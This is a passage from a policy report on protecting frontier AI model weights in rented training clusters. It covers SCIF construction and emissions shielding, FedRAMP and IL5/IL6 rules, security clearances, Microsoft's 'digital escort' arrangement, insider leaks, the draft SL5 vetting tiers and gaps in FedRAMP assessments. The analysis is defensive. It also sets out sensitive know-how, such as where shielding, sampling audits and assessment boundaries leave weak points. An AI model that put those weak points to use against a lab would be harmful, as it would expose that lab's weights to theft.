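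The shielding rules may get stricter. A guide from DAVIS Construction (2025), a building contractor, gives a target of at least 40 decibels of shielding between 10 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz under the "new" guidelines. That much shielding cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10,000. In open air, someone who could have read the signal from a kilometer away would have to come within about 10 meters.

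Emissions are probably a poor way to steal a whole model, because thousands of chips emit at once and the thief would have to recover terabytes, but they are a better way to steal an encryption key, which may be only 256 bits long. A lab with a limited shielding budget should therefore first shield the machines that handle its keys.

Cables between buildings can also be tapped. Unencrypted lines carrying compartmented intelligence between SCIFs must run through a protected distribution system, which makes it hard to reach the cable without someone noticing. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues extends this requirement to encrypted traffic leaving a weight enclave. Someone who tapped the cable could then read the traffic only if the encryption had also failed.

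### What FedRAMP High and IL5 require instead

A good commercial data center with guards, badges, cameras and visitor logs already meets most of the physical requirements that FedRAMP High and IL5 take from the NIST catalog. IL5 also requires the provider to separate government systems from those of other customers. Neither FedRAMP High nor IL5 requires a SCIF.

| | FedRAMP High and IL5 | SCIF |
|---|---|---|
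| Perimeter | Controlled entrances; the provider chooses the wall construction | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling built to a detailed specification |
| Power and cooling openings | Protection against damage and unauthorized access to equipment | Barred air openings, few penetrations, labeled communications cables |
| Intruders | Alarms and cameras; no fixed guard response time | Specified sensors; guards within 5 or 15 minutes |
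| Emissions | No routine shielding requirement | A government specialist decides |
| Construction crew | No equivalent supervision | A security plan that an official approves before the contract |
| Approval | Assessors examine the building as part of the cloud service | An official accredits the space itself |

Secret data falls between the two columns. The Defense Department usually keeps it in an open storage area, which has reinforced walls, complex locks and alarms. SCIFs are built to stricter standards and also protect against emissions.

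A lab that moves from an ordinary data center to an IL5 one gains better records and more separation from other tenants, but the building may be much the same. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that data center standards outside classified settings rarely recommend enough control of emissions to protect a training site from the states that might attack it.

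### Applying the rules to a 100-megawatt hall

At 2 kilowatts per GPU, 100 megawatts would run 50,000 GPUs, which would fill about 700 racks at 72 per rack. The specification doesn't forbid a SCIF of this size, and it has a rule for controlling access when a SCIF is an entire building. But many of its requirements suit rooms where people read documents, and a training hall has far more heat to remove and equipment to replace.

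Cooling is less of a security problem than it might seem, because water can carry the heat out through a few pipes. If the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius as it passes through the hall, removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 2.4 cubic meters (630 gallons) per second. At a typical flow speed, four 24-inch pipes could carry the water in and four more could carry it out. Each pipe's cross-section is nearly five times the 96 square inches at which an air duct needs bars, but a pipe full of pressurized water is a much less attractive route for an intruder. Cooling the same hall with outside air would need about 1,700 square meters of intake, more than the area of six tennis courts, all of it barred.

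Metal pipes can also carry electrical signals through a shielded wall. Under the specification, builders can prevent this by grounding the pipes or inserting a section that doesn't conduct. Designers can put heat exchangers at the edge of the secure area, so that the water running through the servers' cooling plates never leaves it. Outside contractors can then repair the pumps and chillers without going near the GPUs. The cooling control system still needs protection, because an attacker could halt the training run by stopping the pumps.

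Repairs would be harder to reconcile with the rules. If 5 percent of the GPUs need replacing each year, technicians will change about seven a day, along with failed cables, drives and power supplies. Any new part could hide an implant, so the host needs a receiving area outside the secure perimeter where staff can inspect deliveries. Any part that leaves could contain data, so the host also needs somewhere inside the perimeter to destroy failed drives. People who haven't passed the site's vetting need an escort, so a host that relies on the manufacturer's technicians will need many escorts.

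Constant repairs also make motion sensors less useful, since the hall is rarely empty. Alarms on individual racks would help by showing when someone opens a rack without a repair order. The specification doesn't require them, presumably because an office SCIF has no use for them.

A large data center can have more than a thousand construction workers on site, many employed by subcontractors, so they are much harder to supervise than a dozen carpenters building a room for a small company. A practical compromise would be to let ordinary crews put up the outer building and save the strictest supervision for the secure perimeter, the cable routes and the final closing of the walls. If the host keeps adding halls after training begins, barriers must separate the new construction from the running cluster.

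The designers also have to decide where to put the shielding. Thiergart and colleagues currently call for shielding around the secure area and shielded racks for the machines that process protected models. They haven't settled how much the racks should weaken signals, or whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

With rack shielding, each of the 700 racks needs at least four openings, for power, data, coolant in and coolant out, which makes at least 2,800 in total. A technician breaks the shield whenever they open a rack and may not reseal it properly. Shielding the whole building reduces the number of openings, but the shield has to cover a very large area, including truck doors, and one bad seam could be hard to find. Shielding by room looks like the best choice for most of the hall, because technicians can open racks without opening the shield and each room is small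 enough to test. Shielded racks still make sense for the few machines that handle keys.

### Costs, build times and retrofits

There is no good public figure for the cost of a SCIF-standard training hall. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) puts SCIFs in general at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. At those prices, a 200,000-square-foot hall would cost $70 million to $200 million. This estimate is rough because an ordinary SCIF lacks both 100 megawatts of cooling and the economies of scale of a very large building. Still, 50,000 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 billion, so the secure building is unlikely to be the largest expense.

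The government is unsure how much it spends on ICD 705 compliance. Legislation published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) includes a section on estimating this cost and another on a shared accreditation system for the intelligence agencies.

Time may be the bigger constraint. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) estimates that planning, building and accrediting a SCIF usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer. Area Development gave 12 to 18 months for accreditation alone and warned in early 2025 that new rules could double that time. Both estimates are for SCIFs in general, and a 700-rack hall would be an unusual one.

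Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore's *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025) warns that retrofitting these features may cost more than a complete rebuild because the shielding has to become part of the walls, ceilings and doors. It also notes that occupants have to move out during the work. For a cluster earning $2 per GPU-hour, emptying the hall would cost $2.4 million a day in lost revenue, or about $440 million over six months, which is more than twice the upper estimate for building the secure hall.

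A host can fairly easily add better locks, cameras and guards to an existing building, but the distance to the fence, the pipe routes, the cable conduits and the shielded walls are much harder to change. The SL5 task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if these features are already in place.

Builders also have to plan for rules that nobody outside the government can be sure of. A January 2025 memo directed SCIF owners to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, and in October 2025 Stolley and colleagues wrote as though a revised standard were already in force. But Cushman & Wakefield reports that on May 4, 2026, the government withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. It also reports that version 1.5.1 of the specification still applies and that a revision is coming. A host starting construction now would be wise to leave room for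 stronger shielding, even if its sponsor doesn't yet require it.

### When the company accredits its own building

Most labs can't get SCIF accreditation for their own weights, so Thiergart and colleagues adapt ICD 705 for private use. They replace classified information with protected models and secrets, and government clearances with a private vetting system. The company's chief security officer or site security manager becomes the accrediting authority. They list as an open question whether this self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation.

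There is a reasonable case for private accreditation. If no agency will sponsor the building, the alternative is no accreditation. A chief security officer also knows what the hall contains and can write sensible rules for coolant pipes and GPU repairs, while a government official used to offices might not be able to. Spangler and Adler argue in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities* that government agencies have turned ICD 705 into a compliance exercise without the risk analysis it calls for, so they may overprotect some buildings and underprotect others. Both have long careers in government security, but their main complaint is cost, and they don't show that private accreditors would do better.

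Having a chief security officer accredit the building creates a conflict of interest, because the officer works for the company that loses money when accreditation is late. Agencies want their buildings open too, but ICD 705 at least doesn't let the accrediting official grant waivers. The draft's other option, accreditation by the site security manager, is harder to defend. In the government process, that manager writes the construction security plan and the accrediting official approves it. If the same person does both, nobody independent checks the plan.

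A private accreditor also lacks the government's classified threat ratings and its TEMPEST specialists. A lab could still hire an outside firm to test the radio shielding of its hall. DAVIS Construction describes third-party tests of this kind, done with calibrated equipment. The firm could measure how well the walls block a signal, but it probably couldn't tell the lab which foreign intelligence service was trying to listen.

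Self-certification looks more credible when the lab rents the building. In the government's system, a contractor often owns the SCIF, but the agency whose secrets it holds decides whether it is secure enough. A lab can copy this by having its own chief security officer accredit the neocloud's hall, rather than the neocloud's security chief, who would be approving their own company's product. The lab would need a contract that lets its inspectors in during construction, before the builders close the walls, and lets it refuse to move in if the hall fails.

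## How staff are cleared and supervised

Technicians, guards and engineers enter a finished data hall every day with permission, so its walls and alarms don't stop them from stealing. The government's main defense is to decide in advance whom to trust. For classified work, it makes separate decisions about the company and each person.

### The company's clearance and each person's

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information. Despite the name, it mostly concerns the company and the people who run it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles these clearances for the Defense Department and many other agencies, examines the company's legal status and owners and requires certain key managers to hold clearances themselves. DISA asks for cleared "top-level corporate management" at companies that run IL6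 clouds. That doesn't automatically mean every executive, according to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance services.

DCSA also checks whether foreign owners, lenders or directors could influence the company. A company with foreign investment can still be cleared, but DCSA may first require limits on the investor's power. Cleared companies have 30 days to report significant changes, and industry has asked for more time, according to a meeting report from the Information Security Oversight Office (2026).

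A person can't apply for a clearance without a sponsor, which the National Security Law Firm describes as an agency or a contractor with a government contract. A company needs an agency or a cleared contractor to show that the company must see classified information to do a particular job. The government pays for the investigations and wants as few people as possible to know each secret, so it ties every clearance to a government need. A lab guarding its own weights therefore faces the same obstacle in getting clearances as in getting a SCIF.

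A sponsored applicant fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests, often going back ten years. Investigators check the answers against records and, for Top Secret, also interview the applicant and people who know them. Other officials then decide whether to grant the clearance under 13 published guidelines, including those on foreign influence, money problems and past handling of protected information.

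The government grades these investigations by tier. Tier 3 supports a Secret clearance and Tier 5 supports Top Secret, according to the Interior Business Center's *Three Tier Investigative Model*. The government is merging its five tiers into three, but the cloud rules still use the old numbers. Access to compartmented intelligence requires more than a Tier 5 investigation. According to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions*, the applicant must be nominated for a position that requires this access, and the agency that controls the information must approve, sometimes after a polygraph test.

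### Waiting times and later checks

A new hire can expect to wait six to eight months for a clearance. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported that industry applicants waited an average of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last three months of 2025. Its latest figures are higher, at 243 days for Top Secret (20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide) and 197 for Secret (117 of them to decide). The decision is the longest stage for both, and adding investigators would do little to shorten it.

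Some published times are much shorter. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from PAC, the interagency council that oversees vetting, gives 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret in early 2026, the fastest in over a decade, but these figures cover only the investigation. *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for recruiters, lists five ways of measuring the wait and gives 205 and 92 days for a quarter in which ClearanceJobs reported 227 and 156. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office sampled 42 of ODNI's timeliness statistics and found 36 inaccurate. Most published averages also exclude the slowest tenth of cases. A host that gives a date for its staff to be cleared should say which measure it used.

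An agency can make a preliminary determination that lets someone start work before their investigation ends, though this does not necessarily give them access to classified information. These determinations took an average of 23 days for high-risk positions in early 2026. Employers can also save time by hiring people who already have clearances. Within the Defense Department, transferring an existing approval takes about a day. An employer in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to choose a cleared candidate over a better engineer who lacks a clearance.

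Investigators used to re-examine people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten. The government now enrolls people in most positions in continuous vetting, which the *PV Basics Fact Sheet* describes as routine checks for new information that could change the original decision. An arrest or a large unpaid debt can trigger an alert soon after it happens. Someone then has to resolve the alert, and Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that contractors told DCSA unresolved alerts had delayed employees' moves to new programs.

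### Who may work at each tier

IL5 requires staff to have a background investigation. IL6 also requires a clearance, which is separate from the investigation, although both involve the same kind of checking.

| Tier | Who may have access to the systems | Investigation | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | No general nationality rule; an agency can add one | The provider screens its staff; an agency can specify more | None |
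| IL5 | US citizens, US nationals and other "US persons", mainly permanent residents | At least Tier 3 since June 2026 | None |
| IL6 | US citizens | Tier 3, or Tier 5 where one person could do government-wide harm | Secret or higher, plus a facility clearance |
| Top Secret | US citizens | Tier 5, sometimes with a polygraph | Top Secret, approval for each compartment, and a facility clearance |

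A lab can infer from a host's FedRAMP High authorization that the host screens its staff, but not where they live or what their citizenship is.

For IL5, DISA's January 2025 rules required only a Tier 2 investigation for a provider's employees without access to customer data, and Tier 4 for those with access. According to InfusionPoints, the June 30, 2026 version makes Tier 3 the minimum at IL4, IL5 and IL6 and treats everyone with access to the systems as an administrator. This could include developers, on-call staff and suppliers whom a provider had never counted as administrators. Staff who don't yet qualify may be able to keep working under a plan that the authorizing official accepts, so a host could hold an IL5 authorization before all its engineers meet the requirement.

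DISA also requires every IL6 provider to have at least five people with Tier 5 investigations, so that the government can discuss sensitive matters with them. Cleaners and repair workers who enter server rooms but have no login need either an escort or their own investigation, which is Tier 2 at IL5 and Tier 3 at IL6.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

Most people can escort a plumber, because they can tell whether the plumber is fixing a pipe. Microsoft also used escorts for software engineers, whose work is harder to judge. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that engineers in China had helped maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade, supervised by US staff called digital escorts. The systems held IL4 and IL5 data, including material that directly supports military operations.

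A Microsoft engineer in China would file a ticket to take on a repair or update. An escort in the United States would pick up the ticket and meet the engineer on a Microsoft Teams call. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the federal system. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts who handled hundreds of these sessions a month with Microsoft's staff in China.

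The Defense Department's rules barred foreign persons from accessing such systems. Officials suggested that Microsoft, which had a global workforce, hire US citizens to maintain the federal cloud, but the company thought this would cost too much. Indy Crowley, the manager who dealt with the officials, called escorts "the path of least resistance". The arrangement depended on a narrow reading of "access". Because the engineers never touched the keyboard, Microsoft could say that they had no direct access to customer data or systems. DISA eventually defended the practice in the same terms, saying that the engineers only gave guidance to authorized administrators.

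NIST guidance set a precedent by letting uncleared people and foreigners do on-site maintenance under escort, but it required escorts to be "technically qualified" as well as cleared. Insight Global advertised for escorts at $18 an hour, mainly requiring a Secret clearance and listing technical skills as "nice to have". Some of the people it hired were former military personnel with little coding experience.

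The escorts couldn't properly supervise the engineers whose commands they entered. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". An escort told ProPublica that an attack would certainly be caught, but perhaps not before it did damage. The engineer chose the commands and the escort entered them, so in practice the person without access was in control. More training might have helped a little, but the sessions covered so many systems that nobody could have learned them all.

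Microsoft pointed to its other safeguards, including audit logs, automated code review and an internal approval process called Lockbox. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the scheme, said these left minimal risk. That may be partly right, and ProPublica didn't establish that any escorted engineer had attacked the government. But audit logs mostly help after the event, when an agency can still undo a malicious change but a lab can't recover stolen weights.

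Most of the people who might have stopped the arrangement didn't know about it. A former Insight Global contractor, Tom Schiller, complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024, and DISA's inspector general closed the case and passed it to management. When ProPublica asked DISA about escorts a year later, a spokesperson couldn't find anyone who had heard of them. Microsoft said it had disclosed the model to the government, but ProPublica found that the security plan it submitted in 2025 didn't mention foreign engineers or its operations in China. ProPublica also reported that Microsoft confirmed it had used escorts in its Government Community Cloud, a separate service for government customers.

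The rules then tightened in stages:

- In July 2025 Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation and ProPublica reported that he had also ordered an outside audit. A department memo that month ordered a review of cloud providers' insider-threat programs, according to GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*.
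- In September the department limited escorted work to people from "non-adversarial countries". Escorts now had to understand the technology in question, and logs had to record who gave each command, who entered it and which countries they came from, ProPublica reported.
- In December Congress put a ban into law. It covers direct and indirect access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to ProPublica, which had no answer from the Pentagon about how the investigation and audit were going.
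- In June 2026 DISA's new rules limited escorting to physical access, as InfusionPoints reads them. Anyone who runs commands or gives technical support must meet the personnel requirements, whoever is watching.

Sources differ on whom the December law covers. ProPublica describes it as a ban on people based in the four countries, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* says it covers citizens of those countries, even when a US citizen supervises them. A Chinese citizen living in California as a permanent resident would be allowed under the older IL5 rule and ProPublica's reading, but not under GovWin's. Any host with such employees needs a lawyer to read the statute.

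### Leaks by people with clearances

The digital escorts had clearances but lacked skill. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira had both, and each leaked a great deal.

Snowden was a contractor who managed computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA). He had a Top Secret clearance when he copied a huge number of documents and gave some to journalists in 2013. Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, also had a Top Secret clearance and maintained computer networks at an intelligence unit. He shared classified documents in an online chat group for months until the FBI arrested him in April 2023.

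Clearance investigators look for debts, lies and foreign ties because a foreign service can exploit them. But Snowden said he objected to mass surveillance, and Teixeira seems to have wanted to impress his friends. Investigators also examine an employee's past, so they can't find a grievance the employee hasn't developed yet. Both men had far more access than they needed, because people who maintain computers can often reach whatever is stored on them. Engineers who run a GPU cluster's management network can often reach whatever is stored on the cluster, too.

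Vetting for clearances probably screens out some obvious risks and discourages others from applying. Millions of Americans hold clearances, and very few are known to have leaked secrets on a large scale. But nobody knows how many cleared people have passed secrets without getting caught, and someone who wants a model's weights needs only one successful theft.

After Snowden, the NSA brought in a two-person rule for system administrators. Under this rule, one person can't complete a sensitive action alone, so a spy needs an accomplice or a careless partner. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a site has 200 trusted staff and each has a 0.5 percent chance of working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one of them does is 63 percent, and the chance that at least two do is 26 percent, which is still uncomfortably high. Two spies can work together if staff choose their own partners.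 If managers instead draw the pairs at random each day, any two people will be paired about once in 200 working days and can't choose when. This example shows why the NIST catalog suggests rotating the pairs.

The second person also has to understand what the first is doing. Microsoft's escort system was nominally a two-person rule. A lab that requires two people to approve each checkpoint export gains very little if the second approves every request.

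Activity monitoring can catch what a partner misses, such as an administrator who copies files at 3 a.m. or opens folders unrelated to their work. A 2011 executive order, issued before either leak, requires agencies that handle classified information to run insider-threat programs. In Teixeira's case, colleagues noticed a problem without software. His superiors learned in the fall of 2022 that he was taking notes on intelligence and looking into matters outside his job. They told him to stop, but he kept his access. The Air Force later disciplined 15 people. Effective monitoring depends on someone in authority being willing to suspend a colleague's access on incomplete evidence, which is unpleasant and will sometimes be unfair.

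For model weights, a lab can also rely on the bandwidth cap and on searching people for drives at the exit, which work whether or not the thief has a clearance. Neither does much to protect the methods used to train the model. RAND points out that these insights exist partly in people's heads and can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen. A lab has to rely much more on choosing the right people to protect those secrets.

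### Who touches a training cluster

Four groups of people do most of the hands-on work in a rented cluster, and they usually work for different companies.

| Group | Usual employer | What they can reach | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center technicians | The neocloud or its landlord | Servers, drives and cables | Work in pairs, rack alarms and searches at the exit |
| Equipment engineers | Makers of GPUs, servers and switches | Firmware and diagnostic tools | An escort who understands the equipment |
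| Cloud engineers | The neocloud | The management network and often storage | A second engineer's approval for powerful commands |
| Researchers | The lab | Training code and sometimes the weights | Signed code and no direct copying of weights |

The equipment engineers are the closest match to Microsoft's case. When a new generation of GPU fails in an unfamiliar way, the only people who understand the failure may work for the manufacturer, and some may be abroad. A neocloud technician who runs the commands they send is a digital escort, even if the contract uses another term. A lab should ask the host who can send commands to the cluster, from which countries, and whether the person who enters them could recognize a bad one. It should ask the same about remote support from the host's suppliers.

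The government's citizenship rules would exclude far more of a lab's researchers than of a cloud provider's technicians. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. It also cites a count in which 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. Neither figure measures the share who are foreign nationals, since many immigrants become citizens and some of the authors work outside the United States. The labs don't publish their own numbers, but an IL6-style rule would probably exclude a large part of a frontier lab's research staff.

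The government could force a lab to exclude foreign staff. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Under a similar order, a lab could suddenly lose part of its staff in the middle of a training run, so it should at least know which jobs it couldn't fill without foreign employees.

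### What a private employer may check

A lab or neocloud can't copy the government's personnel rules, because the law gives private employers less freedom. Federal law generally forbids them to reject permanent residents or refugees for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. A host with an IL6 contract can therefore require citizenship for that work, but a lab protecting only its own weights usually can't. Federal law also bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs.

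Companies that handle export-controlled technology have long used technology control plans, which are written rules for who may see what and how the company will check those people. Just Security recommends adapting these plans for AI labs, with light checks for most employees and much deeper ones for the few who could move raw weights. Under one set of arms-export rules, companies may ask about an employee's regular travel to certain countries, continuing contacts there and financial ties. The answers are more useful than nationality, since a refugee and a foreign agent can have the same one.

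California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, has laws that make deep background checks harder. If an employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate's character and background, the employer must explain the inquiry, get written consent and let the candidate request the report. These rules are a sensible protection against false accusations, but they also mean a spy could ask to read the findings. Tom Lyons, of an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that such rules can keep companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

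The most serious limit on private investigators is that they can't search the intelligence agencies' files, though they can call former employers and search court records. If a foreign intelligence service has recruited a candidate with a clean record, those files may hold the only evidence.

### The draft SL5 standard's five tiers

Thiergart and colleagues try to build the best vetting system a company can run within these limits. They sort every position into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them.

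Staff obligations increase with the level. At the first two levels, staff sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. From SenL-3 they also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from SenL-4 they give notice of travel. SenL-5 custodians also accept restrictions after they leave the company. The lab rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, a surprisingly small difference given how much more the custodians can steal. Closer monitoring at the higher levels is meant to cover the time between screenings.

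Under the two-person rule, two SenL-5 staff must always be present in any secure area, and everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time. Any sensitive operation on the weights also needs approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. The draft suggests enforcing joint approval with cryptography, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

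Keeping two people in a hall around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten employees, allowing for holidays and sick leave. A lab can afford that. Supervision will be harder in offices, because the rooms where researchers work also count as secure areas. Read literally, the rules would require a researcher at SenL-4 to have an escort at their own desk. A lab would have to either vet nearly all its researchers to the highest level, which defeats the purpose of having five levels, or find custodians to sit beside them all day. A later version of the rules could reasonably set a lower requirement for offices than for the halls that hold the weights.

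The private SF-86 forms also create a new target. Around the time Microsoft was developing its escort scheme, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state stole personal information on more than 22 million people from the US government, most of them applicants for clearances. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a lab's own files which custodians have debts or relatives within its reach. Those files need nearly as much protection as the weights, which a human resources department doesn't normally provide.

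Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but doubt that it's strong enough for SL5. They leave open whether labs will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws to vet people well enough. They also leave open how to screen foreign nationals and staff in overseas offices to an equivalent standard, which is the larger problem for many labs.

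Their doubt seems justified. An OC5 attacker can spend years placing or recruiting one employee, and a company without access to intelligence files has little chance of finding a well-prepared spy. The company would have to assume there is one on its staff and rely mainly on the two-person rule and the bandwidth cap.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of support. Just Security suggests that officials could check a candidate against their own files and give the lab only a recommendation, so the sensitive evidence stays with the government. This would fill the biggest gap in private vetting without requiring a full clearance. But the candidate would have little chance to answer a false report, so labs and agencies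 would need some form of appeal.

It is unclear how soon any of this will happen. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, includes vetting for sensitive AI access on its agenda, but not among the ten areas it ranks as most important. Until a lab has a working arrangement with an agency, it should plan its site as if vetting will miss someone.

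## What assessors check and what monitoring shows

A lab that rents a cluster can't easily see whether the host screens its technicians, patches its servers or reads its alarm logs. It may have to rely on someone else's inspection, which for commercial clouds that serve the government is usually a FedRAMP assessment. For FedRAMP High, the provider decides which systems to include, documents how it protects them and pays a firm to test them. A federal agency then decides whether to use the service, and the provider keeps reporting as long as it wants to stay certified. FedRAMP designed this process to protect agencies' data, so a lab has to work out how much of the evidence applies to the cluster it rents.

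### The provider draws the boundary

The assessment boundary is the set of systems, sites and people that an accreditation covers. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a provider must include everything likely to handle federal customer data and everything likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider applies this test itself. Schellman, a firm that carries out these assessments, says in its briefing *The FedRAMP Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) that FedRAMP's earlier draft guidance on boundaries never became final because the parties couldn't agree on how much protection different kinds of data needed.

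FedRAMP (2026) defines "federal customer data" as material that an agency or its users put into the service, and limits the term to data that agencies own, so a private lab's weights don't qualify. If a cluster holds a lab's training run and nothing in it could affect an agency's data elsewhere, the host can leave the whole cluster outside the boundary and still hold a valid certificate.

Some systems inside the boundary may also protect the lab. Suppose a neocloud runs a government region in one building and the lab's cluster in another, and its engineers log in to both through the same service. An intruder who took over that service could reach agency data, so it belongs inside the boundary, and the lab benefits from the tests on it. But many providers build a separate version of their cloud for the government, with its own staff and systems. This is good for agencies but makes the certificate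 weaker evidence about the cloud that other customers rent.

| Part of the host's operation | When it belongs inside the boundary | What a lab should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Government region | Always | Does the lab's cluster use the same design and settings? |
| Login and management systems | If they could affect agency data | Do the same systems control the lab's cluster? |
| Suppliers' services | If they handle agency data or could affect it | Which suppliers can also reach the lab's cluster? |
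| The lab's cluster | Only if it handles agency data or could affect it | Does the scope document list this cluster and its address? |

The provider must describe each outside service used within the boundary, justify using it and explain what limits the damage if something goes wrong there. A lab should ask to see these descriptions, because they may reveal remote support arrangements that the sales team didn't mention.

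### What the provider documents and the assessor tests

Before the 2026 rules, the FedRAMP High baseline contained 410 controls from the NIST catalog. Providers explained how they met each one in a System Security Plan, a very long document built from Word templates. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, two new records replace the plan. The Certification Package Overview describes the service, its boundary and its suppliers. The Security Decision Record gives the provider's approach and the assessor's findings for each requirement. Schellman notes that providers must document any decision not to implement something.

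FedRAMP has also stopped setting most of the values that many NIST controls leave blank, such as the number of days before an unused account must be disabled. Providers now choose most of these values themselves, so two hosts can meet the same control with very different numbers. A lab comparing them should read the values, because a list of the controls each host meets won't show the difference.

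The provider pays for the whole process, including the assessment firm, according to FedRAMP's *Cloud Service Provider Responsibilities*. The firm needs FedRAMP's recognition, which gives it a reason to be careful, but it also wants the provider to hire it again next year. FedRAMP can do an assessment itself, though it calls this "extremely rare". A lab that wants an assessor without this conflict could pay for its own, provided the contract gives that assessor access to the building and the management systems.

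An assessor must establish both that the provider implemented a security measure as documented, which FedRAMP calls verification, and that the measure works, which it calls validation. For a firewall, the provider first shows the assessor the rules that should block certain traffic, then produces measurements showing that it does. FedRAMP tells assessors to inspect the running service, watch staff at work and question engineers, because a document can't prove that a measure exists.

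FedRAMP recommends that assessors test every control every year but doesn't require it. *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) lists the controls that a Class D provider must include annually and allows up to three years for the rest. The annual list includes log reviews, red-team exercises (simulated attacks) and the integrity of software and firmware. It has only one control from the catalog's physical security family, on who may enter, and none from the families on personnel security and supply chains. A lab worried about insiders and tampered parts may therefore find that the evidence it most wants is almost three years old. It should ask when each control it relies on was last tested.

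Assessors may also test a representative sample. Sampling works well for settings that software copies to every machine, but poorly when an intruder has altered only a few. A 50,000-GPU hall with four GPUs per server has 12,500 servers. If an intruder has altered ten of them and an assessor examines 100 at random, the chance of picking at least one altered server is about 8 percent. Automated checks, which FedRAMP encourages, can cover all 12,500. They help only if an altered server can't fake its own results.

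### From approval to ongoing certification

For Class D, the sponsoring agency reviews the package first, and other agencies can then start from the same evidence. ProPublica reported that many agencies lack the staff for a thorough review, so they depend on the provider's claims and the paid assessor. In the May 2026 preview of its rules, FedRAMP also told agencies not to add their own security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate found a demonstrable need. A private lab can put any requirement in its contract that the host will accept.

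After certification, providers used to submit monthly lists of flaws and have an assessor return once a year. FedRAMP called this continuous monitoring, but found that most people had come to think the term meant vulnerability scanning. The 2026 rules change most of the terms and some of the requirements.

| Before the 2026 rules | Now | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorization | FedRAMP Certification | The name no longer suggests that FedRAMP accepts risk for the whole government |
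| Low, Moderate, High | Class B, Class C, Class D | FedRAMP adds Class A as an entry tier |
| System Security Plan | Certification Package Overview and Security Decision Record | Providers record decisions and results in a form that software can read |
| Continuous monitoring | Ongoing certification | Providers also report every quarter on changes, incidents and accepted flaws |
| Plan of action and milestones | List of accepted weaknesses | Providers explain why a flaw remains and no longer maintain a plan to fix it |

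FedRAMP abolished plans of action and milestones, which listed each known weakness with the steps and dates for fixing it, because providers mostly used them to leave weaknesses in place for a long time. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) now requires a provider to label a flaw "accepted" if it hasn't fully dealt with it within 192 days of evaluating it, and to explain why. This shows the flaw's status more accurately than a plan whose dates keep moving, but it also removes a deadline that customers could complain about. The list of accepted flaws is probably the most useful part of the package for a lab. It would also be useful to a foreign intelligence service, so a lab that gets a copy has to protect it.

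Severe flaws have much shorter deadlines, some measured in hours, according to Schellman. The deadline depends partly on a rating from N0 to N5 for how much harm the flaw could do to agencies. A flaw that exposed a lab's weights but no agency's data could therefore rate N0, the score for flaws "extremely unlikely to have any adverse effects on agencies". The host could fix such a flaw last and still follow the rules.

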